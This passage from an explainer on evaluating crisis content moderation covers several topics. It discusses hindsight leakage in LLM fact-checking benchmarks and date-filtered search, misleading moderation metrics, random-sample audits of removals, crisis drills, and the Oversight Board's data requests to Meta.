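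In one test for recall, the language model Qwen3-14B judged whether 2,554 real claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark were true, without being given any evidence. It then judged them again with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. The model classified the claim that Russia had developed a new COVID-19 vaccine as true with certainty, then as false with certainty once the names were replaced.

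| | Original claims | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| True claims recognised | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False claims recognised | 84.6% | 93.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because the model rejected almost everything without the names, and 68% of the claims were false. The first row alone doesn't show the problem.

Hiding names also removes information that a checker legitimately needs. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before almost all of the claims. It correctly labelled 68.6% of the true claims with the names hidden, compared with 39.4% with the names shown. This comparison is imperfect because GPT-2-XL was less accurate than a system that always answers "false".

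A better clue is that Qwen lost about three times as much confidence in true claims as in false ones, while GPT-2-XL's confidence changed by nearly the same amount for both. A second recent model behaved like Qwen. However, the test accepted only "true" or "false", even though "insufficient evidence" would have been the best answer for many claims about an unnamed person in an unnamed country.

Lu and Setiawan measured the effect of later evidence by finding out when the pages supplied with each claim had appeared. Qwen then judged 2,513 claims twice, once with evidence of any date and once with only evidence dated no later than the claim. Its accuracy was about 84% with all the evidence and 78% with the restricted set, a gap of 6.3 percentage points. Its accuracy with no evidence was 75.3%.

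Only part of the 6.3 points is hindsight:

| Claims | Share of claims | Gain from unrestricted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence with a usable earlier date | 54% | 9.0 points |
| Some evidence with a usable earlier date | 46% | 3.1 points |

In the first group, the model went from having no evidence to having some, so the gain mostly reflects how hard it is to judge a claim without any. The second group's 3.1-point gain is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the restricted set also excluded early pages that nobody could date. On QuanTemp++, a benchmark of numerical claims, the gain was 0.05 points, because 91% of the evidence the model used was already early enough. We therefore can't correct other benchmarks by subtracting six points from their scores.

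The 54% may be the most important figure for crisis moderation, because it suggests that a checker often has to start with no evidence. Some early evidence surely existed, though, on social media or behind paywalls, where dates are hard to recover.

Reducing hindsight from a model's recall can also expose hindsight from later evidence. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representations. At first, later evidence barely affected the classifier because it relied mostly on recall. When they pushed it to rely less on recall, later evidence helped it recognise up to 9.7 percentage points more true claims, compared with 1.5 before.

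### Keeping later evidence out

Many researchers try to restrict evidence with a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on nearly 400 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. They limited their searches to pages dated before each question opened, then had a language model check the results for later information.

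| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page containing a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41% | 55% |

The later information got past the filters in four ways. Some pages had changed since publication, some showed recent headlines beside an old article, and some carried wrong dates. Others revealed the answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

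The leaks made a forecasting model look much better than it was. El Lahib and colleagues measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. They tested this only on 93 questions for which a search had found the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. The same model assessed the pages for leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

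El Lahib and colleagues recommend testing with frozen copies of web pages. A platform needs copies taken every few minutes. Otherwise, a system tested on a post from 9:09 on the night of the al-Ahli explosion might retrieve the New York Times' more cautious headline from 11:28.

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prevents its fact-checking model from using pages dated after the claim's release. The system removes them from search results and stops the model from opening them if it finds the address some other way. It also blocks undated pages and professional fact-checking sites. The model can answer that the evidence conflicts or that there isn't enough of it, and the training gives extra weight to claims for which "not enough evidence" is the correct answer.

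OpenFC averaged 70.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, the best of the systems tested. But its cutoff by date is too coarse for a crisis, because a system judging a post from 9 p.m. could read a page published at 11 p.m. the same day. OpenFC also relies on publication dates, which can be wrong, and can't stop the model from recalling what happened from its training data. Blocking fact-checking sites prevents the model from copying a verdict, but a crisis backtest should include their articles from the minute they appeared, since real moderators could have read them.

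Telling a model to ignore later events helps only partly. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, broke models' explanations into individual claims, estimated how much each claim influenced the forecast and checked when it became public. They could then calculate what share of the influential reasoning came from after the cutoff. For the model Qwen3.5-35B, the results were:

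| Method | Events before the end of training | Events after the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later facts | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Search with a date filter | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Search plus a check of each claim | 1.8% | 3.7% |

The model's training data can't include events that happened after training, so the 16.7% must come almost entirely from the search results. Checking every claim removed most of the leakage but slightly reduced accuracy.

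Training can reduce leakage too. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rewarded models for respecting each case's cutoff, and leakage in forecasts about shares, athletes' pay and court cases fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. They explain that simply erasing knowledge wouldn't work, because the same fact may be legitimate evidence in one test and hindsight in another.

Even a low leak rate needs careful checking. For *OracleProto* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, a language model examined 10,000 filtered search results and found 137 leaks. People confirmed all 137 and found none among 1,000 of the other results. Finding none in 1,000 is still compatible with a leak rate of about 0.3% among those other results, or about 30 missed leaks in the whole set. If a system reads 50 results per claim and 1.37% of results leak independently, it has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak per claim.

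The safest test is to run a new system during the next real event without letting it act on any post. The system records its answers every few minutes, and people score them once they know more. Later information can't influence answers the system has already recorded, but the platform has to wait for a crisis to run the test.

### Measures and how they mislead

No single number can describe how well a platform handled a crisis. These measures cover most of what matters:

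| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | Wrong removals as a share of all removals, by language and place | An average can hide many errors in a small language |
| Wrongful retentions | Posts left without a measure, as a share of those that needed one | Someone has to find the missed posts first |
| Calibration during the event | Share of posts at each score that really break the rule | A calibrated score can still be useless |
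| Views before action | Views a post gets before the platform's first measure | A median hides the few posts that go viral |
| Views prevented | Expected views without a measure, minus actual views | A removed true warning counts as a success |
| Time to correction | Time from decisive evidence to a corrected decision | It leaves out mistakes that nobody corrects |
| Cases left open | Share of cases without a verdict after, say, 24 hours | A low share may mean that the system is guessing |

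The same number of errors can give a high or low error rate, depending on the denominator. In the earlier example of posts about supposed looters, the lowest threshold led to 490 wrongful removals. That was 49% of the 1,000 removals, but only about 5% of the 9,300 harmless posts. A company that wanted to look careful could truthfully publish only the 5% figure.

Averages can mislead too, as with Meta's accuracy figure for its language models. If 5% of 9,500 removals in the main language are wrong, and 40% of 500 removals in a minority language are wrong, the overall error rate is about 7%. A platform should also publish the sample size for each language, because an error rate based on 20 posts is unreliable.

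A classifier can be perfectly calibrated even when its scores have no practical value. If 7% of all posts break a rule, a classifier that gives every post a score of 0.07 is perfectly calibrated, but it scores a threat the same as a weather report. Calibration is worth publishing only alongside the error rates.

A large number of open cases may mean that the team is being cautious or that it has stopped checking. To tell these apart, the platform can also report how many open cases had their last scheduled check on time.

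### Estimating prevented views

The number of posts a platform removes measures its activity but not how many people it protected. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a better measure, "prevented dissemination", which is the share of a post's predicted total engagement that its removal prevented. For example, if a post would have reached 400,000 people and the platform removes it after 100,000, the removal has prevented 75% of its spread.

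Edelson and colleagues estimate that Facebook's removals prevented only 24% to 30% of the predicted engagement. Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) reports that the researchers followed more than 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian during the summer of 2023. Posts took a median of three hours to get half of their engagement. Only 0.7% of the English posts, 0.5% of the Russian ones and 0.2% of the Ukrainian ones disappeared.

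The study provides little evidence about how Facebook handles dangerous falsehoods in a war, because most of the removed posts were some form of spam. Like the Capitol riot study, it measures engagement instead of views, and it can miss the fastest removals because it checks pages at intervals (every six hours for English pages).

The prediction of a post's views is another source of error. The Capitol riot study tested its method on 10,000 posts that had stayed online, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy. This is a sensible check, but removed posts may spread differently from surviving ones. A platform could run a better test by occasionally delaying a limit on harmless spam and comparing the actual views with the prediction. Doing this with calls for violence would be unethical.

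The most serious problem in a crisis is that the measure ignores whether the platform was right to remove the post. If the dam really is failing, preventing 75% of the views keeps the warning from 300,000 people. A platform should therefore report prevented views separately for justified removals, wrongful removals, and removals where the facts are still unknown.

### An audit of 10,000 removals

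In a hypothetical audit, a platform removes 10,000 posts during a flood. Users appeal 500 of the removals, and the platform restores 300 of those posts. It could report that 3% of its removals were wrong.

Auditors then pick 400 of the 10,000 removals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and find that 80 were wrong. That is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 24%. The best estimate for all 10,000 is therefore about 2,000 wrongful removals, of which appeals corrected 300, or 15%.

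The 3% was too low because most people didn't appeal, as on YouTube in 2020. The 60% success rate of appeals would have been too high an estimate, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Speed figures based on appeals also leave out the mistakes that nobody appealed. If half of the 300 restored posts came back within two hours, the platform could report a median correction time of two hours, even though it had corrected only about 7.5% of all its mistakes that quickly.

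The auditors should answer both original questions. They first see only the evidence available at the time of the removal, without knowing whether anyone appealed, and judge whether the decision was reasonable. Then they see the later evidence. Perhaps 50 of the 80 wrongful removals were already unreasonable when the platform made them, while the other 30 looked justified until new facts emerged. Better rules or software might prevent the 50, but the platform mainly needs to correct the 30 faster. Some of the 320 correct removals will also prove to have been lucky guesses.

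A sample of 400 is too small to measure error rates in minority languages. If 500 of the removals are in one such language, the sample will include only about 20 of them, and 8 mistakes among 20 could mean an error rate anywhere from 19% to 61%. Checking 200 of the 500 would narrow this to about 35% to 45%. The auditors then have to weight the results by each language's share of removals, or the language with the extra checks will count too heavily in the overall error rate.

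Auditing removed posts can't reveal which posts were wrongly left up. If the system took no action on a million posts and 2,000 of them needed it, a random sample of 400 would probably include at most one of those 2,000. Auditors can instead sample more heavily from groups where mistakes are likely or harmful, such as posts with high scores or many views, and weight the results in the same way. They still need some random posts from the remaining groups, as in the review queue.

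Some cases can't be settled because the facts never come to light. Suppose auditors find that 80 of the 400 removals were wrong and 280 were right, but can't settle the other 40. The error rate is 20% if all 40 were justified and 30% if none were. Sampling error widens that range to about 16% to 34%. Leaving out the 40 cases would give a single figure of 22%, but would hide the uncertainty about the platform's most difficult decisions.

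Auditors can judge whether a moderation decision was reasonable even when the facts remain unsettled. If a rule allows removal only when evidence contradicts a claim, removing an unsettled claim was a mistake, even if the claim later proves false. The audit should also set a date to review each unsettled case again. The most detailed findings on the al-Ahli hospital explosion took weeks to appear, so an audit that closed after seven days would have missed them.

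### Rehearsals and reviews

A rehearsal can test things that an archive can't, such as whether anyone answers the phone. The platform could replay the invented flood on a private copy of its system at nine on a Sunday evening, without telling the reviewers what will happen. The team would have to find the named owner, switch on the emergency settings and reach the dam's operator on the number in the file. The posts and messages must stay off the live service, because somebody might mistake an invented evacuation order for a real one.

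A good script for a crisis drill includes contradictory reports. For example, an engineer first reports that a dam is sound, and then the fire brigade tells people to leave. The script also includes a genuine warning that someone has mistakenly added to the bank of known content the system matches posts against. A second claim stays unresolved all night, so the only correct verdict is "insufficient evidence". At the end of the drill, someone checks whether the temporary settings have expired.

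Invented events also have the advantage that no model can have learned their outcome in training. But the scriptwriter knows the outcome and may include clearer clues than a real event would provide. A flood rehearsal is less prone to this if it uses old posts from several real floods, with their spelling mistakes and irrelevant jokes, and if an outsider writes the ending.

The platform can hold its first review within a week, while people still remember why they acted, and a second once more facts are known. It should study randomly chosen decisions as well as the famous failures. After changing a rule, it can rerun the backtest, but it should include other events, because a thousand posts about one dam test only once whether the system can recognise a failing dam. A rule that fits those posts perfectly may still misjudge posts about the next dam.

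Meta has accepted some recommendations for this kind of monitoring and review. In April 2026 it agreed to watch for hateful uses of emojis before, during and just after major sporting events. It also agreed in part to study how its ban on passing on official messages from designated groups affects civilians in armed conflicts. The Oversight Board had suggested reviewing a representative sample of removals, for example over six months, to weigh the harm they prevented against the information people lost. As of June 2026, Meta still listed the study as in progress.

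The Board has also asked for a yearly accuracy assessment for veiled threats. The assessment would examine how often Meta misses threats against human rights defenders and how often it wrongly removes political speech. In June 2026, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

### What outsiders can check

Most of these measures depend on data that only the platform has. Rogers explains in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* that outsiders struggle to reconstruct what happened because platforms remove much content before publication and often reduce reach without a visible sign. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on users' experiences and the companies' own reports.

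The European Union's database of moderation decisions is a partial exception. It gives the dates when a post appeared and when the platform removed it, which Truong and colleagues used to estimate takedown delays. But it doesn't record when the platform detected the post or received a notice. A removal after ten days could mean that nobody reported the post until the tenth day, or that a report waited in a queue for nine days. The database also lacks views, reshares and follower numbers, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how many people saw a post or how much spread a removal prevented. Truong and colleagues recommend adding the missing times and simple engagement figures.

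The database also can't show how often platforms make each kind of mistake. It doesn't contain the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to judge whether a removal was correct. It covers only posts that a platform restricted, so it leaves out a video that needed a label and never got one.

Volunteers can supply some of the missing content. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) examines 448 Arabic posts that Facebook deleted, using a survey that collected their text and the penalties that followed. In 55% of cases, Facebook temporarily barred the user from posting or commenting, and in 9% it suspended the account completely. But 44% of the participants lived in Egypt, perhaps because of the organisers' contacts. Like Human Rights Watch's 1,050 cases, the collection can't show how common such removals were.

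In its ruling on the fake Haifa video, the Oversight Board asked for data that would fill some of these gaps. It wants Meta to publish how well its improved tools for detecting AI-generated content perform, split by language, by country and by whether the crisis protocol was active. The data should cover comparable periods before and after the change. Meta partly accepted this recommendation, but that doesn't commit it to publishing every split the Board asked for.

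Such data would show whether a tool that works well in English under normal conditions fails in Persian during a war. They wouldn't prove that the crisis protocol caused the difference, since the posts also change in a war. To test whether it did, Meta would have to keep a small random share of posts under the old settings.

The Board also asked how many "High Risk" labels Meta applied in each quarter of 2026, and said that Meta shouldn't withhold the figure just because Meta has no denominator for it. That is reasonable, but if the number doubled, outsiders couldn't tell whether Meta had become better at labelling fakes or whether there were twice as many fakes.

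Some of the missing figures have existed for years. In an older case, the Oversight Board learned that Facebook calculated separate error rates for human reviewers and its software. The company refused to share them, arguing that the Board didn't reasonably need them to reach its decision.
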